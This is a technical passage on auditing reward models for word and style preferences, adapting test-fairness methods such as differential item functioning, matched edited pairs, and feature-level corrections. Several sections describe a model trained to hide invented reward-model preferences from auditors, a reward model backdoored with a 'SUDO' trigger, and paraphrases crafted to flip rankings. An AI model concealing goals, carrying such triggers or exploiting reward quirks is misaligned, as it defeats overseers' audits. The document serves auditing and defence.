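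$$\text{SMD} = \sum_k p_k \left( \bar{r}_k^{\,\text{with}} - \bar{r}_k^{\,\text{without}} \right)$$

Here p_k is the share of responses containing the word that fall at quality level k, and each r̄ is an average reward at that level. Suppose the word adds 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 to the average reward at the three levels, which hold 10%, 30% and 60% of the responses containing it. The weighted average is 0.17 on the reward model's own scale, so the auditor can divide it by β.

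The weights come from responses that contain the word, so the auditor can compare the result with the reward gap when the word is deleted from those responses. If the natural responses show an effect of 0.17 and deletion shows none, the word probably accompanies something else that raises the reward and that the quality ratings don't capture.

### Words that help some responses more than others

DIF is uniform when the odds ratio is the same at every ability level, and non-uniform when it changes with ability. The worked example is close to uniform. For a non-uniform case, suppose the reward model prefers 30 of 50 weaker responses with a word and 20 of 50 without it, but prefers 20 of 50 stronger responses with the word and 30 of 50 without it. The odds ratios are 2.25 and 0.44, and the combined Mantel-Haenszel ratio is exactly 1. An auditor who looked only at the combined ratio would conclude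 that the word has no effect.

Logistic regression can detect both kinds:

$$\ln \frac{P}{1 - P} = b_0 + b_1 q + b_2 w + b_3 q w$$

P is the probability that the reward model prefers the response, q is the response's rated quality, and w is 1 if the response contains the word and 0 otherwise. If b₃ is zero, b₂ is the word's effect at every quality level. Otherwise, the effect changes with quality, and b₃ measures how. As the policy improves, a word that helps only weak responses may matter less, and one that helps only strong responses may matter more.

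The choice of comparison response also affects what the auditor can detect. Most good responses beat a weak comparison response with or without the word, so these wins provide little evidence about the word's effect. Penfield, Gattamorta and Childs address a similar problem with questions worth several marks in *An NCME Instructional Module on Using Differential Step Functioning*. A single DIF value doesn't show which marks the difference affects, so they examine each step between marks separately. An auditor who counts wins could similarly use a weak, a medium and a strong comparison response for each prompt.

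### Choosing and cleaning the matching score

Publishers usually match people on their scores on the same test that contains the questions being checked. Zieky acknowledges that this looks circular. To reduce the problem, ETS runs a preliminary analysis, removes questions with high DIF values from the matching score, and calculates the final DIF values with the revised score. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, calls this step criterion refinement.

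In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) applied DIF to about 100 language models. The models were the test takers, and the groups were the languages of translated benchmark questions. To put difficulty in each language on the same scale as difficulty in English, they used the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages, a quarter of the total, as anchors. They could then tell whether a question had become harder in translation or the models were weaker in that language. They concluded that the instability in difficulty across languages came from specific questions.

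In an audit, people might rate responses for accuracy, completeness, clarity and style. If the word "crucial" itself affects their style ratings, the auditor can leave style out of the matching score, although the score will then not account for real differences in style. The auditor can instead black out the word before people rate the responses.

The auditor must not take the matching score from the reward model, because a reward includes the word's entire effect. In a 50-question test, the suspect question contributes only a fiftieth of the score. Suppose the reward model scores two responses at 3.0, and "crucial" accounts for 0.5 of one of those scores. Both responses beat a comparison response that scores 2.8. Responses with the same reward always get the same result, so matching on reward would give an odds ratio close to 1 however large the bonus for "crucial" was.

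Human ratings can also hide part of a reward model's preference. If raters like "crucial", they will rate responses containing it too highly, and the auditor will match those responses with ones that lack the word but are better in other ways. The result will show only how much more the word raises the reward model's scores than the raters' scores. That may be what a developer wants to know if the raters' tastes are similar to those of the intended users.

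Noise in the ratings is a harder problem because it can create the appearance of a preference that doesn't exist. Suppose responses with "crucial" are better on average and deserve 0.5 more reward for reasons unrelated to the word. If 70% of the variation in ratings within each group reflects real quality and the rest is noise, matching removes only 0.35 of that difference. The remaining 0.15 looks like a preference for the word. With a β of 0.05, the auditor would predict a 20-fold rise in the word's odds even though the word has no effect. Averaging several people's ratings reduces this error. Using only three quality levels, where Maeda and Lu sort students into ten levels, adds to it because responses at the same level can still differ in quality.

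As a check, an auditor can also reverse the comparison by matching responses on reward and comparing their human ratings. If responses with the word get lower ratings than others with the same reward, the reward model seems to overvalue them. Dorans (2013), in *ETS Contributions to the Quantitative Assessment of Item, Test, and Score Fairness*, describes a similar analysis called differential prediction, which tests whether scores predict an outside result, such as performance in college, equally well for different groups.

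If the word tends to appear in better responses, random noise makes it look overvalued in the first comparison and undervalued in the second. Random noise therefore can't explain a word that looks overvalued in both, though a difference the raters never noticed could.

### What natural text saves and costs

This method's main advantage is that it uses real responses, so nobody has to decide where "crucial" fits, and no rewriter changes the rest of the sentence.

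The auditor can also reuse the same ratings for many words. To test 200 words, they rate one set of responses and sort it once for each word, instead of making 200 sets of edits.

To limit false alarms across many tests, Dhar and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which is less strict than the Bonferroni correction. With 200 words, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × k / 200, where k is its position in the list. The auditor then flags the word with that p-value and every word before it. The threshold for the smallest p-value is 0.00025, the same as Bonferroni's, but it rises to 0.0025 for the tenth. If the tests are independent, at most 5% of the flags are false on average. Tests of different words on the same responses are not fully independent, so the 5% is approximate.

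Testing rare words this way takes many responses. Maeda and Lu left out any question that fewer than 100 people in either group had answered. If a policy uses a word in 0.1% of its responses, the auditor would have to generate about 150,000 responses to find the 150 in the worked example, so editing takes much less work for a word this rare.

The most serious limitation of matching is that it only accounts for differences that the ratings measure. Responses with "crucial" might also be more formal or contain more headings, and matching on a single quality rating won't balance these differences. An edited pair holds them fixed, at least when the edit changes nothing but the word.

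### Test questions edited in pairs

Testing researchers also used edits to find out why questions showed DIF. In *Exploration of Causes of Bias in Test Items*, Scheuneman (1985) tested 16 hypotheses about features that might affect Black and White test takers differently, using five or six questions for most hypotheses. The questions came in pairs, with the suspected feature in one version and missing or changed in the other.

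The two versions appeared in separate sections of real GRE exams, and the sections were distributed so that the people who got each one were equivalent on average. For ten of the 16 hypotheses, the edit affected the two groups differently. Because the effects were complex, she concluded that uncontrolled factors had also influenced the results. The study appeared again in 1987 as *An Experimental, Exploratory Study of Causes of Bias in Test Items*.

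Examiners can't easily give the same person both versions of a question, because seeing the first would affect their answer to the second. A reward model retains nothing between scores, so it can score both versions. This removes a source of noise that Scheuneman had to average out over many people, but it doesn't remove the uncontrolled factors. If those factors complicated pairs that a specialist wrote for an exam, they will probably also affect pairs from an automatic rewriter.

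Scheuneman looked for an interaction, meaning a difference between two effects:

$$\text{interaction} = (\text{effect of the edit on group 1}) - (\text{effect of the edit on group 2})$$

An auditor can use the same formula with prompt types as the groups, for example to check whether "crucial" raises the scores of medical answers more than those of jokes. Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured an interaction when they compared reward models with people on the same edited pairs.

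In *Evaluating Hypotheses About Differential Item Functioning*, Schmitt, Holland and Dorans (1992) explain how observational studies of questions from real tests can suggest what might cause DIF, and how randomised studies can then test those ideas with specially constructed questions. They treat the randomised studies as a form of causal inference and recommend standardisation or logistic regression to estimate the size of the effects. Their advice also appeared in a 1993 book chapter.

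An audit of common words can follow the same order. The auditor can search natural responses for words associated with large reward differences at equal quality, then build matched pairs for those words alone. For rare words, the auditor has to start with edits.

### From total scores to individual features

Ramineni and Williamson (2018), researchers at ETS, made similar comparisons in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*. They investigated notable differences between e-rater's average scores and human readers' for certain demographic groups on the GRE. A difference in total scores doesn't identify its cause, because e-rater combines several features into each score.

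Zhang, Dorans and colleagues (2017) moved the analysis to individual features in *Differential Feature Functioning in Automated Essay Scoring*. Their method compares essays of similar quality from two groups to see whether a feature, such as word length, still differs between the groups. If it does, that feature may explain part of the difference in total scores.

For a reward model, the groups can again be responses with and without the word. The auditor compares their average length, number of headings and formality at each quality level. Suppose high-quality responses with "crucial" average 340 words, and equally good ones without it average 260. The reward model may be responding to length. The auditor can match on length as well as quality, or use an edited pair to hold length fixed.

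A reward model doesn't expose a short list of features as e-rater does, so the auditor has to choose which ones to compare.

### Which words accompany DIF

Maeda and Lu studied which words appear in questions that show DIF. They analysed 42,180 questions from English and mathematics tests for American pupils in grades 3 to 11, with results from 20 states and territories between 2013 and 2023. They trained DeBERTa, the language model behind the ETS essay scorer described earlier, to predict from a question's text whether it would favour one group over another. They then used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the words in the input, to estimate how much each word contributed.

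They repeated this for eight pairs of groups. The predictions explained 4% to 32% of the variation in DIF (R²). R² was highest for girls and boys, and lowest for Native American and White pupils, where only 4,682 questions had enough data. Most of the variation therefore came from chance or from things that DeBERTa could not learn from the text.

| Favoured group | Some of the leading words |
|---|---|
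| Girls, compared with boys | narrator, summarize, relationship, feelings |
| Boys, compared with girls | growth, decay, rounded, nearest |
| Black pupils, compared with White pupils | multiplying, quotient, equation, fraction |
| White pupils, compared with Black pupils | grams, aaron, clock, john |

Many of these words reflect what the tests were meant to cover. "Summarize", for example, tends to appear in writing questions. Maeda and Lu suggest that girls may write better than boys with the same overall score. Removing "summarize" would not change that, and removing the writing questions would make the test worse. Zieky gives a similar example of a mathematics test that is mostly algebra. The total score matches people well on algebra but poorly on geometry, so a fair geometry question can show DIF.

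The names are more suspicious, since it shouldn't matter whether a mathematics problem is about Aaron. But names often appear in problems that tell a story, and the story could explain the difference. Maeda and Lu warn that their word scores show correlations, not causes. The list also contains words such as "an" and "is", which they consider likely to be noise. When they trained the same model twice from different random starting points, the two sets of word scores correlated at only 0.60, so they averaged the two sets.

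They also replaced the most influential word in each question with a placeholder. For words that favoured girls, the change in the prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the word's score. This confirms that DeBERTa was using those words, but not that the words affected pupils, because no pupil answered the altered questions.

An auditor should expect natural responses to yield a similar mixture of real faults and words that the reward model is right to favor. If the quality ratings mainly reflect accuracy, the word "because" may show a large effect since responses that contain it explain their reasoning. That would be a fault in the matching score, and the reward model would be right to value the explanation. But the share of real faults may well be higher for a reward model than it was for these tests, because the test writers had followed fairness guidelines meant to keep out biased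 wording, whereas developers rarely screen preference data for stock phrases.

### Reviewing a flagged word

Zieky writes that no statistic can determine whether a question is biased, because that depends on what the question is for. On a licensing exam for nurses, women may find a question about breast cancer easier than equally able men do. The question is fair if every nurse should know the answer, but it might be unfair in a test of general knowledge.

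Reviewers should therefore examine a flagged result before deciding whether it shows bias. ETS test developers may use a class C question only if the test needs it and the cause of the DIF does not seem to be bias. They must document the reason, and an independent reviewer must agree that the question is necessary. When the DIF results arrive after people have taken the test, reviewers who did not work on the test, including people from outside ETS, examine every class C question. Before reporting scores, ETS removes any question they judge possibly unfair.

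An auditor could review a flagged word in a similar way, before training begins:

1. Check whether responses with the word differ from the others in length, format or some other feature that the ratings missed.
2. Build matched pairs to find out whether the word itself changes the reward.
3. Read the responses and decide whether the word does useful work in them, given what the policy is for.
4. Record the decision and the reason for it, and have someone who did not train the reward model check both.

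We can answer the second question with matched pairs, but the third takes judgement. A bonus for "contraindicated" (medically inadvisable) may be justified in a system that advises doctors, because it is the precise term. In a system that talks to patients, the same bonus would teach the policy to use a word many of them don't understand.

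## Word preferences that edited pairs fail to reveal

A reward model that favours "contraindicated" only in medical answers may not show this preference in an audit that uses general prompts. Even when the responses in each pair differ only in the word or phrase being tested, the average reward gap can hide a preference that training would amplify. This happens when a word's effect depends on the topic, the other words in the response or how the sentence reads.

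### Preferences that exist in one context

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic taught a language model about 52 preferences that reward models supposedly have, then trained it to conceal what it had learned. Teams of auditors tried to find out what it was hiding, and some failed after tens of hours of work. The researchers made the preferences up, so they are not evidence about any real reward model. But they illustrate the forms that such a preference could take. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, quote about 20 of them, including these:

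| Context | What reward models supposedly prefer |
|---|---|
| Answers in Spanish | A colour word |
| Answers in Hindi | No English loanwords |
| Recipes | Chocolate, even where it doesn't belong |
| Ruby code | Method names that end in an exclamation mark |
| Answers that mention a chemical element | Its atomic number in brackets |
| Answers that contain numbers | At least one decimal place, as in "August has 31.0 days" |

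Suppose a real reward model added 1.0 to the score of a Spanish answer for containing a colour word, and 2% of the audit's prompts were in Spanish. The average gap across all prompts would be 0.02. If the gaps had a standard deviation of 0.9, the auditor would need about 16,000 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, even when testing only one word.

Training responds to the gap in each context, not to the average. With a β of 0.2, an average gap of 0.02 predicts that the odds of using the word will rise by about 10%. In Spanish answers, the odds are actually multiplied by exp(5), or about 148, so a colour word that starts in 1% of Spanish answers would end up in 60% of them.

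When Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy added lists to responses, scores rose sharply for how-to guides but hardly at all on average, which is an example of dilution. "Goblin" is another likely case, because OpenAI applied the reward that favoured it only under the Nerdy system prompt. That prompt was used for 2.5% of responses, so if an audit had sampled system prompts in proportion to their use, a gap of 1.0 under the Nerdy prompt would have averaged 0.025 overall.

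The best remedy is to divide the prompts by context and test each group separately. On Spanish prompts alone, nine pairs would be enough to detect a gap of 1.0. An auditor who tests 200 words in 50 contexts runs 10,000 tests and needs a much stricter threshold, but about 35 prompts per context would still be enough. That makes 1,750 prompts for each word, compared with 41,000 if the prompts are not divided. Testing all 200 words would still take 350,000 edits, and detecting smaller gaps would take more.

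This only works for contexts on the auditor's list. Languages and programming languages are easy to list, but few people would think of "answers that mention a chemical element". That context also depends on the response, so sorting prompts by topic would not isolate it.

The preferences that Kocher and colleagues found depended on the text they used. Their method runs a language model and its fine-tuned version on the same text and counts which tokens the fine-tuning made more likely. On an open copy of the Anthropic model, it found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 preferences. Ordinary web text revealed "chocolate" and "Kotlin". Multilingual text revealed colour words such as "verde" and "rosa", and maths problems revealed "odds", which matches an invented preference about how to write probabilities. The method needs next-token probabilities, so it does not work directly on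 a scalar reward model, but the preferences an auditor finds in a reward model also depend on the prompts they choose.

An auditor can look for preferences in contexts that nobody has listed by seeking an explanation for one pair at a time, as He and colleagues do. A single Spanish pair with a large score difference could lead the auditor to suspect that colour words affect scores in Spanish, even if the audit contains few Spanish pairs. Most of the explanations suggested by He and colleagues' explainers failed at least one test, so the auditor has to check each one on new prompts from the same context.

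### Opposite effects that cancel

A word can also raise scores in some contexts and lower them in others. Suppose "certainly" adds 0.3 to the scores of casual replies and subtracts 0.3 from those of technical ones, in an audit with equal numbers of each. The average gap is zero, so even an equivalence test with thousands of prompts would lead auditors to classify the word as harmless.

With a β of 0.05, training would multiply the odds of "certainly" by 403 in casual replies and divide them by 403 in technical ones. If the word starts in 0.1% of both, it ends up in 29% of casual replies and almost no technical ones. Its overall rate rises from 0.1% to 14%, although the average gap implied no change, because the rate in technical replies can fall by at most 0.1 percentage points.

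If the auditor suspects that casual and technical prompts differ, about 70 prompts are enough to detect a difference of 0.6 between the two groups. If they don't know which kinds of prompts might differ, they can build two pairs for each prompt, each from a different response, and check whether the two gaps are correlated. If "certainly" helps one casual reply, it should help the other, so the gaps will be correlated even though they average zero. In this example, the correlation would be only 0.1, and detecting it would take about 780 prompts.

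A correlation shows that something about the prompt matters but doesn't identify what it is. To find out, the auditor can read the prompts with the highest and lowest gaps, guess what distinguishes the two groups, and test the guess on new prompts.

### Words that act together

An audit that changes one feature at a time can't detect effects that depend on a combination of features. BABEL's high marks from e-rater came from several rewarded features whose effects added up, but in a neural network, two features together can have a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

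To measure this, the auditor makes four versions of each response in what statisticians call a two-factor design. Here are invented average scores for the word "crucial" and bold text:

| | Without bold | With bold |
|---|---|---|
| Without "crucial" | 5.00 | 5.05 |
| With "crucial" | 5.05 | 5.30 |

The interaction is the amount by which the combination exceeds the sum of the separate effects:

$$\text{interaction} = r_{\text{both}} - r_{\text{word}} - r_{\text{bold}} + r_{\text{neither}} = 5.30 - 5.05 - 5.05 + 5.00 = 0.20$$

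Each feature alone adds 0.05 to the reward, which multiplies the feature's odds by 2.7 when β is 0.05. If the two effects added up, a response with both features would have 7.4 times the odds of one with neither. The actual factor is exp(6), or 403.

Interactions between words are hard to test because there are so many combinations. A list of 200 words contains 19,900 pairs of words and 1.3 million groups of three. Each interaction is also harder to measure than a simple gap, because it is the difference between two gaps and contains the noise of both. If the noise is independent, the auditor needs twice as many prompts to detect an effect of the same size.

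The main experiment in *BiAxisBias* (2026), a study of bias in language models, had 18 conditions that changed one factor at a time, so it could not identify interactions between factors. Identifying them took a separate test of all 24 combinations of four factors, with 33,600 responses across seven models. The largest two-factor interaction was between the task and the sentiment of the question, and its size varied about sixfold across models.

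An auditor can score fewer texts by choosing perhaps 20 features with suspicious reward gaps, adding a random half of them to each copy of a response, and fitting a regression with a term for every feature and every pair of features. Each scored text provides evidence about all 190 pairs. For an interaction of 0.20 and the same noise as before, this takes roughly 4,000 scored texts, compared with about 170,000 if the auditor makes a separate version for every pair. However, a response with ten planted features doesn't read like anything a policy would write. Adding each feature less often makes the responses more natural but means scoring more of them. Groups of three or more remain impractical to test, except for a few that the auditor has a reason to suspect.

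Repetition is easier to test because the number of versions grows only with the number of doses. The auditor adds the word once, twice, three times and so on, and plots the average change in score. This is an invented dose curve for "crucial":

| Uses | Average change from no uses |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.02 |
| 2 | +0.05 |
| 3 | +0.16 |
| 5 | +0.40 |
| 8 | +0.10 |

A standard audit would test only the first row, a single use, and find almost no effect. Five uses raise the score 20 times as much as one. Responses with five uses are very rare early in training, but a policy could reach them gradually because each additional use up to five raises the score. Training would be much less likely to reach them if one use lowered the score and only five raised it.

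Repeating a word makes most responses worse, so the curve needs a comparison. The auditor can repeat a control word the same number of times and ask people to judge the highest-scoring versions. Testing 20 words at five doses takes 100 edited versions of each response, or 200 with one control for each word.

### Scores that change with a paraphrase

Sometimes a reward model's preference depends on exact phrasing in a way that rules about single words can't capture. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), researchers at ETH Zurich looked for such cases in four reward models, starting with pairs that each model had ranked correctly. Some of the pairs came from 2,312 comparisons about harmlessness, and the rest tested whether the model preferred true answers to false ones.

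They reversed the rankings in three ways:

1. They used the reward model's gradients to find the tokens with the most influence on each response's score. GPT-4o then reworded the text at those places, and the process repeated until the ranking flipped.
2. They added a warning to the better response and a sentence such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users" to the worse one.
3. They added the word "SUDO" to prompts for a reward model that someone had deliberately trained on poisoned data, so that this word would reverse its preferences.

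The researchers then looked inside the reward models with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network that translates a model's internal activations into a long list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. They trained a small classifier to tell the original pairs from the flipped ones, using either the raw activations or the SAE's features. They also trained a correction that adjusts the reward according to those features. This table gives the results for the larger of two Skywork models on the harmlessness pairs:

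| Change | Classifier accuracy, raw activations | Classifier accuracy, SAE features | Flipped rankings corrected | Original rankings still correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 50.9% | 94.6% | 20.5% | 93.8% |
| Added sentences | 68.9% | 93.9% | 81.3% | 96.1% |

The SAE made flipped pairs much easier to recognise, but the correction fixed only a fifth of the paraphrased ones. Suppressing the suspicious features, a simpler method, fixed 29.5% but made 14% of the correct rankings wrong.

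These figures describe pairs that the researchers had managed to flip, so they do not show how often an ordinary paraphrase would flip a pair. Some edits also change more than the wording. A reader might reasonably trust an answer less if it carries a warning that it may be misleading. In one published paraphrase, a calm reply to someone who drinks to relax becomes "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to", which is a worse answer.

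This study gives only partial support for the idea that an auditor can find what matched pairs miss by looking inside the model. The classifier learned from examples that the researchers had already produced by testing inputs, and it may partly recognise GPT-4o's style of rewriting. It also reads layer 12, but in an earlier Skywork model of the same size, *reward-lens* (2026) found that the score difference between two responses reached half its final value only about 90% of the way through the network's 32 layers. The features at layer 12 may therefore describe the text more than the model's preference.

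The SAE is more useful as a source of candidates to test. Highlighting the tokens that contributed most to the suspicious features consistently revealed the added sentences and "SUDO", but the results for paraphrases were more scattered. An auditor could highlight tokens in ordinary responses the same way and test the ones that recur. This requires access to the reward model's weights and a new SAE for each model.

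Without that access, the auditor can paraphrase each response five times and make the same one-word swap in every version. If the gap changes sign between paraphrases, its average poorly predicts what the policy will gain from the word in any particular sentence. The check needs five times as many scorings, plus one rewriter call per paraphrase. Both responses in a pair use the same paraphrase, so side effects of the rewriting largely cancel.

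### Reward models with several scores

Some reward models calculate several scores for a response and combine them. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, describe ArmoRM, which has 19 scoring heads. Each is a row of weights that predicts one kind of rating, such as correctness, honesty or code style. A small gating network reads the prompt and decides how much each head should count:

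$$R(x, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big[\,r_i(x, y) - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}(x, y)\,\big]$$

Here r_i is the score from head i, and the weights g_i(x) are never negative and add up to 1. The last term penalizes verbosity, because most of the heads tended to score long-winded responses higher.

This design makes context effects likely. Suppose a word raises one head by 0.04 and lowers another by 0.04. If a coding prompt gives these heads weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the word raises the reward by 0.024. If a medical prompt reverses the weights, the word lowers the reward by 0.024. A change of this size is not small for ArmoRM. According to *reward-lens*, the average score difference between better and worse responses is 0.02 to 0.10 in ArmoRM, depending on the quality being compared, and 4 to 10 in Skywork.

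The verbosity penalty has a similar weakness. Wang, Xiong and colleagues chose each λ so that the adjusted score had no correlation with verbosity on one dataset, UltraFeedback. The adjusted score can still favor long answers to some prompts and short answers to others if these preferences cancel out across the dataset, and they may not cancel out on other data.

An auditor can record all 19 scores and their weights for every pair. The model already computes them, so the only drawback is that the extra tests require a stricter threshold. These records can also help trace a preference to its source. ArmoRM has one helpfulness head trained on ratings from about 200 people in the United States and another trained on ratings from GPT-4. If "crucial" raises only the second head's score, the preference probably comes from GPT-4's ratings.

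That reasoning assumes the heads measure what their names suggest. An independent audit of ArmoRM tested this by counting how often each head gave a higher score to the response that people preferred. A head passed if it did so in at least 65% of pairs and the difference was statistically significant. One head passed on 800 pairs from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, and 17 passed on RewardBench. The audit reported that 18 passed on HelpSteer2, where people had rated each response separately for five qualities.

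The last column of this table covers HelpSteer2 pairs whose responses differed clearly on the named quality and little on the other four.

| Head | Anthropic pairs | HelpSteer2, overall preference | HelpSteer2, named quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.3% | 64.5% |
| Coherence | 46.9% | 63.7% | 67.1% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 60.5% | 85.7% |
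| Verbosity | 39.0% | 57.8% | 95.0% |

The audit concluded that the heads work and the Anthropic pairs were the wrong test. This is clearly right for verbosity. A verbosity head should recognise long-winded responses whether or not people like them, and 39% may only mean that people usually chose the more concise response. The case is weaker for the helpfulness and correctness heads, which improve little even on pairs selected for those qualities. The 85.7% for complexity comes from only 35 pairs.

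The audit's counts are also unreliable. Four of the five heads in the middle column fall below its 65% threshold, which is inconsistent with its count of 18 passes. Several of its labels, such as "engagement" and "relevance", don't match any of the 19 heads that Wang, Xiong and colleagues list, so the audit may have mislabeled some scores, though the five labels in the table do match.

Before relying on a head, an auditor should therefore test it on pairs that differ mainly in the quality it is named after. This test requires human ratings for each quality, which cost more than a single preference judgment. Even then, the heads overlap. On the Anthropic pairs, the scores for helpfulness and correctness had a rank correlation of 0.94, so a word that raises one will usually raise the other.

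### Graders that change their verdicts

A language model that acts as a grader may give a different verdict when the same two responses appear in the opposite order. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed 21 graders each pair in both orders. A grader with no order bias would choose the first response 50% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 12.5 and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Flash and Qwen also gave nearly the same verdicts when they saw a pair again in the same order, so repeating a test without switching the order does not reveal this bias.

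A low average can also hide order bias, because order effects can cancel. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a grader compared texts for political science research. Given identical requests again, it chose the same winner 98.6% of the time. In one of the studies, its average order bias was only 0.003 on a probability scale, yet 8.5% of its verdicts changed when the order was swapped. Other graders are far less stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026) reports an average error rate of 31.4% after a swap for eight graders judging responses that contained advertising. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 contradicted itself on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset of long texts.

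Order bias is a particular problem for matched pairs because the two responses are almost identical, so little else separates them. Suppose a grader would choose the version with "crucial" 55% of the time without order bias, but has an order bias strong enough to pick the first of two equal responses 88% of the time. If the version with "crucial" always comes first, the grader chooses it in 90% of comparisons, which looks like a huge preference. If the auditor uses both orders and averages the results, the figure is 52.1%. The direction is right, but the measured effect is less than half its true size, and the auditor needs over twice as many pairs to detect it.

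Verdicts also vary from run to run. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare 29 pairs of similarly good responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the majority verdict, and for more than a quarter of the pairs, over 20% did. It took 11 runs for the majority verdict to match that of all 50 with 95% probability. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness, reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

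An auditor estimating an average preference rarely needs a settled verdict on any one pair, so it is better to run each pair once in each order and spend the rest of the budget on new pairs. For 400 pairs, that is 800 calls, or between $0.80 and $12 per word at the prices Soumik gives. Eleven runs in each order would cost 11 times as much. If the grader's provider reveals the probabilities behind a verdict, the auditor should average those instead, because they can show a shift too small to change the winner. *Tampered ML* (2026) found that order often changed a grader's stated confidence and the length of its reasoning even when its verdict was correct in both orders.

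Swapping the order of the responses does not remove a preference for their wording. In Soumik's tests, swapping changed the graders' bias towards certain styles by at most 0.06. Asking the graders to reason step by step reduced this bias more, by about a quarter for Claude Sonnet 4 and a fifth for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A panel of graders can also help when the auditor uses it in place of human judges. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that panels of three different models were less biased when their prompts and rating scales could also differ, though a panel of three triples the number of calls. But if a single grader supplies the reward in training, the auditor has to test that grader with the exact prompt and scale used in training, because the policy will learn from that grader's preferences, not the panel's.

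## Correcting a preference and testing it again under optimisation

Suppose matched pairs and human ratings both indicate that a general reward model overvalues "crucial". The developer has to correct the model because it is too useful to drop. A developer can drop a reward that exists only to encourage one style, as OpenAI did with the Nerdy reward.

The simplest correction subtracts the average measured gap from the score of every response that contains the word. If that gap was 0.20, repeating the audit on the same pairs will give an average gap of exactly zero. This follows from the arithmetic, so it doesn't show how a policy trained on the corrected scores will write. More elaborate corrections can also leave that uncertain.

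### Retraining on new pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues and He and colleagues retrained reward models on pairs in which only the rejected response had the fault, which can teach a model to penalise it. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* introduces a method called CROME that labels some pairs as ties instead. It builds its training data in four steps:

1. A language model reads each prompt and lists the qualities that a good answer to it needs, such as accuracy.
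2. It rewrites existing answers to make one of these qualities better or worse. The better version becomes the chosen response in a new pair.
3. A program attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use there, so it labels the pair a tie.
4. The program keeps only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

For a tie, the loss depends on the difference Δ between the two scores:

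$$\text{tie loss} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln \sigma(\Delta) + \ln \sigma(-\Delta)\big], \qquad \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.693, when the scores are equal. A difference of 1 raises it to 0.813, but a difference of 0.2 raises it only to 0.698. Because removing a difference of 0.2 lowers the loss so little, training may leave it in place, although with a β of 0.05 that difference multiplies a word's odds by 55.

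CROME doesn't need a list of faults, which helps with preferences that nobody has discovered. When the researchers built the new pairs around five preset features (emoji, length, formatting, fluency and active or passive voice), the reward model did clearly worse on RewardBench. They also tried treating paraphrases of one answer as ties. Of their variants, this is the closest to a matched pair for a word, but it helped less than the unrelated questions.

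The main version raised the RewardBench accuracy of a scalar reward model from 79.1% to 85.5%. The researchers also tested a version that compares two responses directly. To test for length bias, they used items where the correct response was at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one, and accuracy rose from 63.5% to 83.2%. When they trained policies on the choices of the original and corrected models, the correction reduced average response length much less than this gain suggested, from 3,572 to 3,445. The corrected model still produced a better policy, with a length-adjusted win rate of 59.9%, compared with 52.4% for the original.

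### Removing a direction

Fein and colleagues correct a reward model without retraining it. They collect its final activations for responses with and without a feature, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p, and they remove the part of each activation h that lies along it:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

The strength α is usually 1. Since the score is w · h, removing p at this strength is equivalent to replacing the weights w with w − (w · p)p. The average activation difference between the two sets of responses points along p, so the corrected weights give it a score of zero. If a developer builds p from the audit's matched pairs, the average gap on those pairs will therefore be zero by construction, as it is when they subtract a fixed bonus, and they will need new pairs to test whether the correction generalises.

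Some corrections did generalise. The researchers built one direction from answers with and without the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". On RewardBench 2 responses where the original and corrected models disagreed, GPT-5.1 rated the corrected model's choices as more uncertain. A correction based on one phrase had thus changed how the model scored uncertainty in general. The researchers intended this, but a direction built from "crucial" could similarly affect every way of stressing a point.

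Five reward models averaged 70.1% accuracy on RewardBench 2 both before and after the uncertainty correction, and 69.3% after the length correction. Fein and colleagues call this harmless because the loss was reliably below five points, but that is a lenient threshold, since about five points separate the top five models on the leaderboard.

The right correction strength varies by model. One test measured whether each reward model preferred statements of high confidence when the answer was correct. For one Skywork model, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at a strength of 1, then fell to 0.01 at 1.5. For another, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13 at a strength of 1.

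Removing a direction did not correct the preference for agreeing with users. It couldn't reduce the reward for agreeing with a wrong suggestion without also reducing the reward for agreeing with a right one, or causing other problems. The same problem could arise with a word that is padding in some responses and useful in others.

### Suppressing individual features

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to reduce a reward model's preference for Markdown. They generated 500 matched pairs, each containing the same response with and without Markdown. For every SAE feature, they measured how much more active it was in the Markdown version and how consistent that difference was across pairs. They kept the ten features with the largest and most consistent differences. Whenever the reward model scores a response, they set those features to zero and convert the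 rest back into activations.

They tested this on RM-Bench, which has three versions of each answer: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. The correct answer has the richer style in Easy comparisons, the styles match in Normal ones, and the wrong answer has the richer style in Hard ones. On average over six reward models, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on Hard but fell by 5.1 on Easy and 1.0 on Normal.

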